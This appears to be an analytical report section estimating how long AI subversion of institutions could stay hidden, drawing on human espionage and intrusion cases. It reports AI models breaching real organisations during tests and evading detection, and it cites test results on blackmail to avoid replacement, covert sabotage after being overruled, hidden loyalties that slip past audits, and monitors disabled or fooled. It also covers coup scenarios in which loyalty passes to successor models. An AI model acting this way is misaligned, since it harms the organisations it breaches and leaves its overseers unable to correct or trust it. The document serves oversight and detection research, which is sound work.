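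Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test involving an outside company's environment, then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Three different models were involved, and all mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation, so they had no reason to hide from the systems' owners. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

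The earliest incident took place in April, so it stayed hidden for between 12 and 16 weeks. Most of that time passed before anyone looked. Anthropic had the transcripts from the start, and once it searched them, it found the incident in about a day. Ames's bank records had also gone unexamined for years.

The review resembles an opened archive more than an ordinary investigation, because Anthropic searched a whole body of records without first suspecting a particular run. It found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. That rate applies only to this kind of test, with safeguards off, and only to the kind of incident the review looked for, a model getting onto the internet when it should not have. The search could have missed a model that misused access it was supposed to have.

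Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let the model access for the test. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Anthropic paused some AI training because of its own three cases.

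### The Indian organisations that noticed nothing

In a notice of 15 October 2026 on its *Advisories* page, India's government computer emergency team, CERT-In, wrote that several AI companies had told it that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations had detected the access. In every disclosed case, the AI company found it in an internal review and reported it.

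CERT-In did not name the companies or organisations or give any dates, so it is impossible to measure how long these cases stayed hidden. Indian organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, but the rule did little here because the organisations had noticed nothing.

The models mostly got in with credentials that the organisations had left exposed, and then read files, which may look much like an employee opening the same files. CERT-In now advises organisations to keep their logs for at least 180 days. If an intrusion stayed hidden for longer than that, the victim could be unable to check the AI company's account of it.

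Other cases are harder to time. NDTV also mentions, without dates, a breach of an Australian government system, the compromise of some US government sites, and disclosures by Google. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

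People found most of the known cases by searching records that the AI companies held. There may be other incidents that nobody can date or count, because a company has not searched its records or a customer running a model kept no transcripts. The known cases are also narrower than those in earlier sections. The agents broke into computers during tests, mostly to finish a task, and none is known to have gained lasting influence over an institution's decisions.

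### How human intruders compare

Security companies measure something close to the hidden period, called dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects him. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a global median of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim detected the intruder without outside help, 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, told the victim, and five days when the intruder announced himself, usually with a ransom demand. In 2011 the overall median was more than a year.

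Hugging Face noticed its attack in about two days, much sooner than Mandiant's median victim. It specialises in AI and used AI models to sort its security alerts, an advantage few organisations share. The attack was also very noisy. The two organisations that missed Anthropic's models did worse than the median, if the comparison is fair.

Mandiant's median dwell time may not be a fair comparison, because dwell time counts the days an intruder is inside, and the intrusions by Anthropic's models probably ended with their test runs. They were short but discovered late, as in the case of Abujihaad, the American sailor. The median also covers only intrusions that somebody found and hired Mandiant to investigate.

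Human intruders have stayed undetected in computer systems for much longer than any AI agent on record. Hackers entered the reservation database of the hotel group Starwood in July 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 but did not discover the intrusion until September 2018, more than four years after it began. The hackers had a reason to stay hidden because they wanted to keep collecting guest data. The agents at Hugging Face had less reason, because they were trying to pass a test that would soon be over.

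### Why days are the wrong unit

The agents at Hugging Face did far more in a few days than a human intruder could. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the company's count of their actions, starting with the preparations on 9 July.

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |
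| Total | 17,613 |

The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds over the campaign's roughly 108 hours, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July. A human intruder making one considered move every five minutes, eight hours a day, would need about 180 working days to make as many. Security researchers writing for SC Media studied eight and a half hours of the agents' activity and judged that a human team would normally have spread it over weeks or months. The researchers work for a company that monitors such threats and has some interest in making them sound alarming, but the count of actions comes from Hugging Face.

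The count overstates what the agents achieved, because many attempts failed and different agents repeated one another's work. Dubach also notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its figure for how long the campaign lasted, so the rates are approximate. A better measure is how far the agents had got by the time anyone could react. On 11 July they posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting confidential information from one of its servers. By Willison's account, they went from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours. Detecting an intruder within two days is fast by human standards, but it would have been too late here.

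CERT-In described a separate campaign in which human attackers used freely available AI tools against Indian targets, and the time from first access to final damage fell from days to a few hours. Organisations that had made only partial repairs suffered a larger attack within days.

The agents' speed also makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. Reading the 70,000 messages and files on the agents' board at ten seconds each would take one person 24 working days, about five times as long as the agents took to write them. Hugging Face avoided a similar delay by giving its log of more than 17,000 events to AI models, which did in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models from the leading companies, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

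## Where the comparison with human infiltrators holds for AI and where it fails

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in from outside. An AI model that drafts an agency's assessments or runs its computer network already has authorized access, as Ames did. Several security specialists have compared such models to human insiders, but they disagree about whether the models would be easier or harder to catch.

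### Three views of the AI insider

In their memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call the danger from AI models inside government "functionally indistinguishable" from the danger posed by human staff. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They use the American government's definition of an insider, which requires only authorised access and the capacity to do harm with it, intentionally or not. AI models now have that access. They run on classified military networks, and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have also leaked information, sabotaged work and lied about it. The memo cautions that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to real use.

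The argument depends heavily on its definition, which also covers a careless clerk who loses a file. The claim is about the kinds of harm an insider can do, so it could be correct even if AI systems stayed hidden for far longer or far less time than people do.

In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to detect than human ones. They argue that software can take in more information, spot more of the patterns in it and so learn better how to avoid detection. They acknowledge that few real cases were known, and the one they mention is a robot that "kidnapped" twelve other robots.

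Graves is more hopeful because an agency can pause, copy and question an AI model in ways that are impossible with a human officer. She thinks Philby is the closest human parallel because he shaped what his colleagues believed. She also compares the problem with Israel's failure to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority. No traitor was involved, and the mistake became obvious only when the attack came. A model that decides which reports an analyst sees could create a similar blind spot, which might last until events exposed it.

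The table compares a human infiltrator with an AI system on eight points that affect how long either could stay hidden.

| Feature | Human infiltrator | AI system | Likely effect on the hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive and money | Payments sometimes leave a trail | No payments | Slightly longer |
| Accomplices | A sponsor's officers may defect | None for a rogue AI, some for a planted loyalty | Much longer for a rogue AI |
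| Handler | Police can watch meetings | No meetings | Longer |
| Inspection | Bank records and files, but not thoughts | Logs, training data and internal activity | Shorter, if somebody looks |
| Repeated testing | A few polygraphs in a career | Thousands of tests on identical copies | Shorter for frequent misconduct, little changed for rare misconduct |
| Shared flaws | Finding one mole seldom exposes the next | Finding one fault exposes every copy | Shorter |
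| Speed | Months or years to do serious damage | Sometimes hours | Little changed, but more damage within it |
| Posts held at once | Usually one | Possibly thousands | Either way |

### Motives, accomplices and handlers

Intelligence officers traditionally sort the motives of human agents into money, ideology, compromise and ego, as Mulligan (2026) notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future*. Money leaves the best evidence of the four, and investigators would find no payments in an AI case. But they would lose little, because most recent American spies took no money either.

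Models can still act as if they had motives. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies by putting each in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the main version, the model was told to serve American interests. It then read that the firm was changing direction, that an executive would replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers closed off the harmless options, for instance by making the other directors unreachable. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers made a small addition to its instructions.

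The models' behavior depended heavily on their circumstances. When models faced replacement but had no conflict of goals with the firm, Claude Opus 4 still attempted blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. No model attempted blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. In a parallel set of runs about leaking documents, one model leaked them once without either pressure.

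Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use when it published the study, and The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. The control runs still matter for detection because an employer has a written record of a model's instructions and of any plans to replace the model, so investigators can recreate the situation and see whether the misconduct recurs. They had no such way to test what had tempted Ames.

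A rogue AI's biggest advantage over human moles is probably that it pursues its own ends and has no sponsor who could expose it. Seven of the eleven moles in this history were exposed by people or records from the side they secretly worked for. An AI with a secret loyalty lacks this advantage. Somebody has hidden a disposition in it to serve one party while appearing to serve its users, and either that party or whoever planted the disposition could talk.

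A model also needs no secret meetings. Mulligan says that if local police catch an intelligence officer meeting an agent, the officer can expect expulsion at best and the agent can expect prison at least. He thinks cheap cameras and AI that analyses people's movements will make such meetings riskier. Human spies may therefore become easier to catch, but this surveillance doesn't work against software. A sponsor who wanted to give a model new orders, though, would have to send them as input, which the institution can record.

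### Inspecting the system

An institution can search an AI system far more thoroughly than it can search an employee. Anthropic found its April 2026 break-in within about a day of starting to look, because it had kept the transcripts. But nobody can read every transcript, and a sample may miss rare misconduct. If a model slants one answer in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 300 answers at random has a 3% chance of seeing a slanted one, and would still have to recognise it. AI monitors can read far more, but they may share the model's blind spots.

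A model's written reasoning is useful but unreliable evidence of its intentions. OpenAI's 2025 experiment on cheating showed that a model could learn to leave its intention out of the text. Developers have therefore begun to examine what happens inside the model as well. Graves reports that the translation tool from the Claude Mythos Preview cheating case also suggested that this model and Claude Opus 4.6 suspected they were being tested more often than they admitted. The translation is imperfect, so this is evidence of concealment but not proof.

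In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internals or training data, failed.

A later experiment came closer to reproducing a mole's allegiance. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of a freely available model to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved normally. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the loyalty.

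Auditors who could only prompt the models then tried five techniques. When they did not know whom the model served, none of 3,150 attempts worked, even though some auditors knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and many others still failed completely.

A 17% success rate is better than it sounds because attempts are easy to repeat. If they were independent, ten would give an 84% chance of at least one success. Finding the right name is harder. With 200 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible sets of circumstances and 20 trials for each combination, an auditor would need 200,000 trials. Lamerton and Roger consider such a blind search impractical even for a fairly modest list.

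Such a search could also flag innocent models. In automated audits where the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of runs with the planted loyalty and 70% without it. Leading questions can draw such answers from almost any model, much as Golitsyn's description of "Sasha" could fit almost anyone.

Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor rated how worrying each conversation looked in random samples of 100 training conversations. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When a thirty-second was planted, one of the three worst-rated conversations was planted, which would still be enough to prompt an investigation. These were small models, and Lamerton and Roger warn that more cleverly designed data might pass the check. An agency that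 buys a finished model usually cannot see its training data.

It is less clear how much inspecting a model's internals adds. *AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools by giving them to an AI investigator, which examined 56 models with planted behaviours. Tools that examined internal activity sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied questions. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the investigator. Success also depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour and how well they had trained the model not to confess. Graves is right that agencies can inspect a model's internals, but they may not understand what they find.

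### Testing it again and again

The CIA gave Ames two polygraphs in nine years. A developer can put a model through thousands of tests in a day, and each copy starts with no memory of the others. Such testing should expose frequent misconduct quickly, but it works less well if the model can tell it is being tested.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was a test. The model classified the scenario as a test in 324 of 500 runs and resorted to blackmail in about 21 of those (6.5%). It classified the scenario as real in 107 runs and resorted to blackmail in about 59 of those (55.1%). In the remaining runs it gave no clear classification. The difference suggests that tests can understate misconduct, but what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour.

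Tests also lose value when developers train models to pass them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Its low blackmail rate therefore gave false reassurance, as Ames's second polygraph did.

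A different kind of training carried over better. The researchers trained an experimental model on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced misconduct on the original tests as much as training on the lookalike scenarios had, with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Later Claude models' scores of zero therefore probably reflect some real improvement, but the test that once exposed the problem can no longer measure how much.

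New tests still find misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve recent models in a fictional AI laboratory whose managers had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as normal. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Most models sometimes interfered without permission but told the team, so the interference was hidden only very briefly.

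Unlike a human spy, a model that has acted covertly may admit it when asked, which is encouraging. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues discuss at length, the project leader asked Gemini whether the run had used the approved settings, and Gemini admitted what it had done. Hidden loyalties were much harder to expose by asking, probably because the developers had trained those models to keep them hidden. Direct questions may therefore work better on a model that acted covertly on its own initiative than on one trained to hide something.

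Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test contributed to the sabotage. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced misconduct, partly by experimenting on Gemini itself. The figures cannot be used to rank the models or estimate how often any of them would do this at work.

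### Copies, posts and speed

Every copy of a model has the same planted flaw, whereas an arrest rarely exposed more than a few of the HVA's agents. Suppose each copy had an exposure rate of 0.02 a year, roughly the upper limit for an established East German agent. If 100 copies misbehaved and ran that risk independently, the combined rate would be about 2 a year, and there would be an even chance of at least one being exposed within about four months. The developer could then withdraw every copy at once.

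That reasoning fails if nobody recognises a local fault as part of a larger one. An official who catches a misleading summary may correct it and move on. If several departments use the same model, they may receive the same slanted account and take their agreement as confirmation. Only copies that act on a hidden loyalty add to the risk of exposure, so a model that does so in three offices is no more exposed because thousands of other offices use it too.

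Holding several posts at once can also protect a subverter. Philby saw Volkov's accusation because he happened to hold one crucial job. A model used widely within an agency might summarise complaints, check drafts and sort security alerts, so it could intercept warnings from several directions. No real case is known, but *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI every day or several times a week, so the opportunity is growing.

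Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented case in which a foreign service corrupts a popular AI coding tool and its developer finds out nine months later. The nine months are fictional, not an estimate. The more useful part of the scenario is the aftermath, in which companies and agencies have to rebuild everything the tool wrote because they cannot tell the safe code from the corrupted code. Removing a human mole usually meant an arrest. A developer could withdraw a widely used model in an afternoon, but repairing its work could take years.

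An AI's speed matters most for break-ins and theft, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. It matters much less for slow manipulation, because an institution makes decisions at its own pace. A model that writes a thousand times faster than an analyst cannot distort more annual assessments than the agency produces. But it could search far more of the institution's records for opportunities before anyone reacted.

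### Models are replaced, so a lasting subversion must pass to the next one

A mole may stay in one service for twenty years, but developers replace their models within months. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues tested models including four versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, the oldest of which had come out the previous November. An institution that switches to a new version may end the old model's subversion without learning of it, much as Krase's retirement ended his. Slow procurement would give the old model more time. Unlike Krase, a retired model can still be examined if the developer keeps a copy, though few people may think to do so.

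A flaw can recur in the next model without any plan, because successive models learn from similar data. Models from several companies used blackmail in tests in 2025, though nobody had passed the behavior from one to another. But Anthropic could see that flaw, and within about five months it had trained its models to stop showing it in tests. A subversion that lasted for years would have to survive each round of training and stay hidden.

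Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, explains how a secret loyalty might do that. In its scenario, the head of an AI company first replaces its human developers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to build a loyalty to him into the next generation, and that generation builds it into the one after. No other human needs to know. Eventually the company sells the models to governments and armed forces, which test them carefully but too late, because the AI systems that prepared the models for testing were already loyal to him.

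Banerjee and Aarne think secret loyalties this sophisticated are the most severe long-term threat to AI systems. They also describe a version with no human sponsor, in which a model with its own aims tampers with its successor's training. Companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research, so a model could have many chances to do this.

There is some experimental evidence that one model's edits can greatly change how another model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues made training conversations about ethical dilemmas and had Claude rewrite the draft answers to better match Anthropic's published principles. The resulting model misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting. The experiment was small and its purpose was benign, but a model with a hidden aim might be able to make edits that worsen another model's behavior.

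There are good reasons to doubt that a loyalty could survive many model generations. Suppose a company replaces its model three times a year and each handover has an 80% chance of preserving the loyalty. The chance that it survives is 26% after two years and below 4% after five. If each handover succeeds 95% of the time, the figures are 74% and 46%. How long a loyalty would last depends almost entirely on this probability, which nobody has measured.

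Each handover also requires new training data or altered code, which gives inspectors another chance. Automated auditors saw the loyal behaviour in only 3 of 300 audits of further models from the loyalty experiment, for which the planted data was more diluted. A loyalty that appears so rarely is very hard to find, but it might also fail to appear when its beneficiary needed it. A loyalty that steered an institution every week would leave much more evidence.

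Forethought, like Banerjee and Aarne, accepts that the danger lies mostly in the future. In April 2025 it judged that deception trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. It expected automation to remove the obstacle of technical work, though detection might improve too. Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody else's behalf. The hundreds of agents that worked together against Hugging Face showed considerable agency, but they did so for a few days and were not secretly serving anyone.

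The experiments with small models have since weakened the claim that planted deception is easy to discover, at least for auditors who can only question the model. Auditors have a better chance if they can examine the training data. In Forethought's scenario, though, that data belongs to the person who ordered the model's loyalty. Outside auditors would need a right of access that the head of the company could not withdraw, much as Zuma could not dismiss Madonsela.

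## An estimate of how long AI manipulation of an institution could stay hidden

No AI system is known to have steered an institution for years, so any estimate has to start from human cases. The starting point is the yearly exposure rate of the group of people whose position is most like the AI system's, corrected for cases nobody caught. Each route to exposure that the AI system removes lowers this rate by some factor, and each new route it creates adds a rate of its own. The time by which half of all cases come to light, in years, is 0.69 divided by the final rate.

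| Human class | Exposure rate per year | Half discovered within | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intruder | About 23 | 11 days | Covers only intrusions that somebody found |
| Company hiding misconduct | 0.19 | 3.6 years | Rests on one auditor's collapse |
| Established American mole | 0.045 | 15 years | Assumes that discovery ended a quarter of careers |
| Established East German agent | Below 0.02 | Over 35 years | Rests on a similar assumption |

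Errors in the adjustments multiply. If three adjustments could each be wrong by a factor of two, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of eight, so only a range makes sense.

### Agents on systems that keep logs

An AI agent that goes beyond its permissions on someone else's computers is most like a human network intruder. The rate at which human intruders are detected suits noisy attacks such as the one on Hugging Face. It is much too high for quiet ones, which two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure and all the Indian organisations failed to notice. A quiet intrusion is discovered only when the AI developer searches its own records, so how long it stays hidden depends on how often the developer searches and how much each search finds.

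Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how much a search finds. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR and found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The break-in had stayed hidden for about seven months. The July search had found three of the four incidents now known.

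If a developer searches its records every six months and each search finds three-quarters of the incidents still hidden, half of all incidents would be found within four months and nine in ten within about eleven. With yearly searches, those times would be eight months and nearly two years.

Gaps in the records would lengthen these periods. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If a developer's searches missed a quarter of such traffic, as the lower figure implies, it would take a little over five months to find half of the incidents, and the searches would never find a quarter of them.

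A reasonable range for a quiet intrusion is therefore four to eight months, if somebody searches and the logs still exist. This range may not hold for later agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become much more robust within months. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

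### A model that tilts an agency's judgements

A model that drafts assessments and ranks the reports analysts read is most like a mole in a senior analytical post, such as Montes. But a rogue AI has no sponsor, bank deposits or past recruiting attempts to give it away. Of the routes that exposed the eleven moles, only the ones that exposed Montes (an uneasy colleague) and Rocha (not public) might still apply. Two-elevenths of the moles' exposure rates is less than 0.01 a year. The rate would be higher for a model with a secret loyalty, because its sponsor could give it away.

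The agency could also discover a tilt by rechecking old judgements, or when events prove them wrong. The best guide to how much a recheck might find is an experiment in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Human auditors with AI assistance fully identified 17% of the sabotage planted in research records, and the best AI auditor identified 32%.

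| Exposure route | Rate per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's unease, or an unknown route | Under 0.01 | Two of eleven moles |
| Yearly recheck of past judgements | 0.19 to 0.39 | Assumes each recheck finds 17% to 32% of hidden tilts |
| Events that contradict the judgements | 0.10 | Assumes one revealing event every five years, and an even chance that someone traces the error to the model |

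Half of such tilts would still be hidden after about six and a half years without rechecks, or after one and a half to two and a half years with yearly rechecks. If nobody rechecked and no event revealed the tilt, it would probably outlast everyone who worked with the model.

The agency will usually have replaced the model before then. If it replaces the model every year, the chance of discovering the tilt while the model is in service is about 10% without rechecks and 25% to 39% with them. Most tilts would end before anyone noticed them, although an agency that kept the old drafts could still find them later.

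How long manipulation could stay hidden depends heavily on the kind of bias. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to catch a constant political bias fairly easily, which would cut the hidden period to months or less. An agency could give a model the same evidence twice, with the countries' names swapped, and compare the two drafts. That test would miss a model that slanted only rare, important assessments.

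There is little evidence yet that models manipulate real agencies. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) notes that the summer 2026 study of agentic misalignment also examined models that manipulated ratings, though only in simulations. It also describes a small real incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked by Anthropic to produce examples of using web pages, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The message was classified as spam and never reached the investigation. The incident shows how false information could enter an institution, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to influence one, because it was completing a demonstration.

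### Models that check models

When models check other models and people see only the summaries, the closest human comparison is companies whose auditors depend on them for information, which had an exposure rate of 0.19 a year. If shared blind spots halve that rate, as in the earlier example of a checker trained on much the same data as the model, half of the faults would take more than seven years to come out.

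Having independent people read some of the raw records would shorten this time. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, combining two human audits of the same records raised the average identification score by about half, from 21.9% to 33.9%. If a second, independent check raised the company rate of 0.19 by the same proportion, half of the faults would be discovered in about two and a half years.

The two cases of delegated oversight fit a range of two and a half to seven years. The 737 MAX fault stayed hidden for two years and eight months. Horizon's lasted 14 years by the shorter count, but at the halved rate about one fault in four would last that long. Replacing the models might not end the problem, because the agency might keep the same arrangement.

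Some layers of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains sections on automated monitoring and on Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. For the review of another section, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. In that *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers who had seen only the report would have found it harder to reach that conclusion.

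### Signs visible from outside

An institution that has stopped noticing a problem might still leave signs of it in public. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) looks for such signs through interviews with 14 experts and hypothetical scenarios. In one scenario, a defence ministry lets an AI system manage military supplies after little testing. The system reroutes stock according to its own view of the threats and makes purchases that commanders did not intend. Its explanations satisfy the officers who question it. After six months of drift, a war begins and forward units run short, but the ministry cannot quickly stop relying on the system.

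The six months are invented. The date of the war sets the length of the hidden period, so if the war had begun three years later, the drift would have lasted three years longer. Removal also takes a long time in the scenario, because the ministry has already reorganised its supply chain around the system by the time of discovery.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for purchasing that becomes concentrated among fewer suppliers, budgets that depart from stated strategy, contract changes that gradually widen an AI system's powers, and results that do not match the institution's aims. Procurement and budget records often go back decades, so investigators can compare the years before and after the system arrived. Less formal signs include job advertisements that reveal cuts to safety staff and official statements that change from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven".

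These signs have innocent explanations too. A logistics system that worked well might also favor three suppliers over ten. The same problem arose with the Italian town budgets, where an odd pattern justified sending an inspector but not dissolving the council. Bollinger and colleagues rate institutional records as easy to obtain but only moderately useful, and think open sources are "unlikely to catch the compromise directly".

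Their experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. This could help find an escaped agent, but an authorised system may send such traffic every day. The paper also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which collected more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents of behaviour such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold. But the collection includes only transcripts that users chose to post, so it will mostly miss manipulation that users did not recognise.

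Another sign is that staff check a system's work less carefully. The researchers found that operators tend to review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. An agency could count how often its staff overrule a system. A fall might only mean that the system had improved, so the agency would also need to insert errors deliberately and check whether staff still caught them.

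### Audits, elections and courts keep their own pace

Audits and elections do not happen sooner because a subverter works faster. Laws fix election dates. Auditors need time to obtain records and interview people, and the institution needs time to reply. Courts have to give defendants time to prepare. A government cannot simply abolish these delays to keep up with software, because they can protect innocent people, including officials who are wrongly suspected, as Brian Kelley was.

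Outside review can lag by months even when the developer cooperates. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research covered models as of 15 July 2026 and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. A developer that releases three models a year would release its next one at about the same time as such a review. AI progress may also be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

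Defenders use AI too, which is a strong argument against assuming they will fall behind. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. At ten minutes each, one person working full time would have needed more than 700 years to read those 9.2 million. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

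AI review therefore probably shortens the hidden period most where complete logs exist and the misconduct leaves a recognisable trace, such as an internet address. It helps less with a slanted assessment, which leaves no such trace. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. AI can speed up the reading, but someone still has to decide to look, and Anthropic's transcripts went unread for a long time.

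### Testing the estimate with planted cases

An institution could replace some of these assumptions with measurements by planting its own cases of manipulation and counting how many go unnoticed.

Suppose an agency secretly puts 20 slanted drafts into its normal work, and staff find six of them, or 30%, within a year. That corresponds to an exposure rate of 0.36 a year, at which half would be found in about two years. If staff also found three real slanted drafts that year, the agency could estimate that there had been about ten. These estimates are rough, because with only 20 planted drafts the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. They also assume that the planted drafts are as hard to spot as the real ones.

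Inspectors in the United States similarly try to carry simulated weapons or explosives past airport screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but the detailed results are classified. International Airport Review cites an unnamed source who told ABC News that the screeners failed about 80% of the time. Even if this unofficial figure is right, it measures whether screeners catch an object within minutes, not how long a hidden arrangement lasts.

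A test is useful only if someone acts on the result. In 2019 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the TSA had set no time frames for fixing the weaknesses its covert tests revealed. After a later round of tests, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them among the TSA's leaders. The rules required a formal response within 90 days, but there was still none nearly five months after the report.

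Shenoy and colleagues ran the closest published equivalent for AI research. One human expert, standing in for a rogue AI, carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors made 104 audits of 90 minutes each, knowing that about half the records were sabotaged. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. The auditors entirely missed 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage.

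False alarms would be an even bigger problem in ordinary work, where sabotage is presumably rare. If one record in a hundred were sabotaged and the auditors performed equally well, fewer than 2% of the records they flagged would actually be sabotaged. The test may exaggerate the difficulty, since the saboteur knew the honest results beforehand and real auditors might have more than 90 minutes. It also used only one saboteur, and another might be easier or harder to catch.

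METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. He found several, though none severely undermined the company's main claims about risk. METR later explained that its researcher, acting in place of an AI model, had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes. A current AI model would therefore find it much harder to evade them, at least while it plans in text they can read.

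*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that summer, which produced a 61-page internal report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. The public received only a broad summary.

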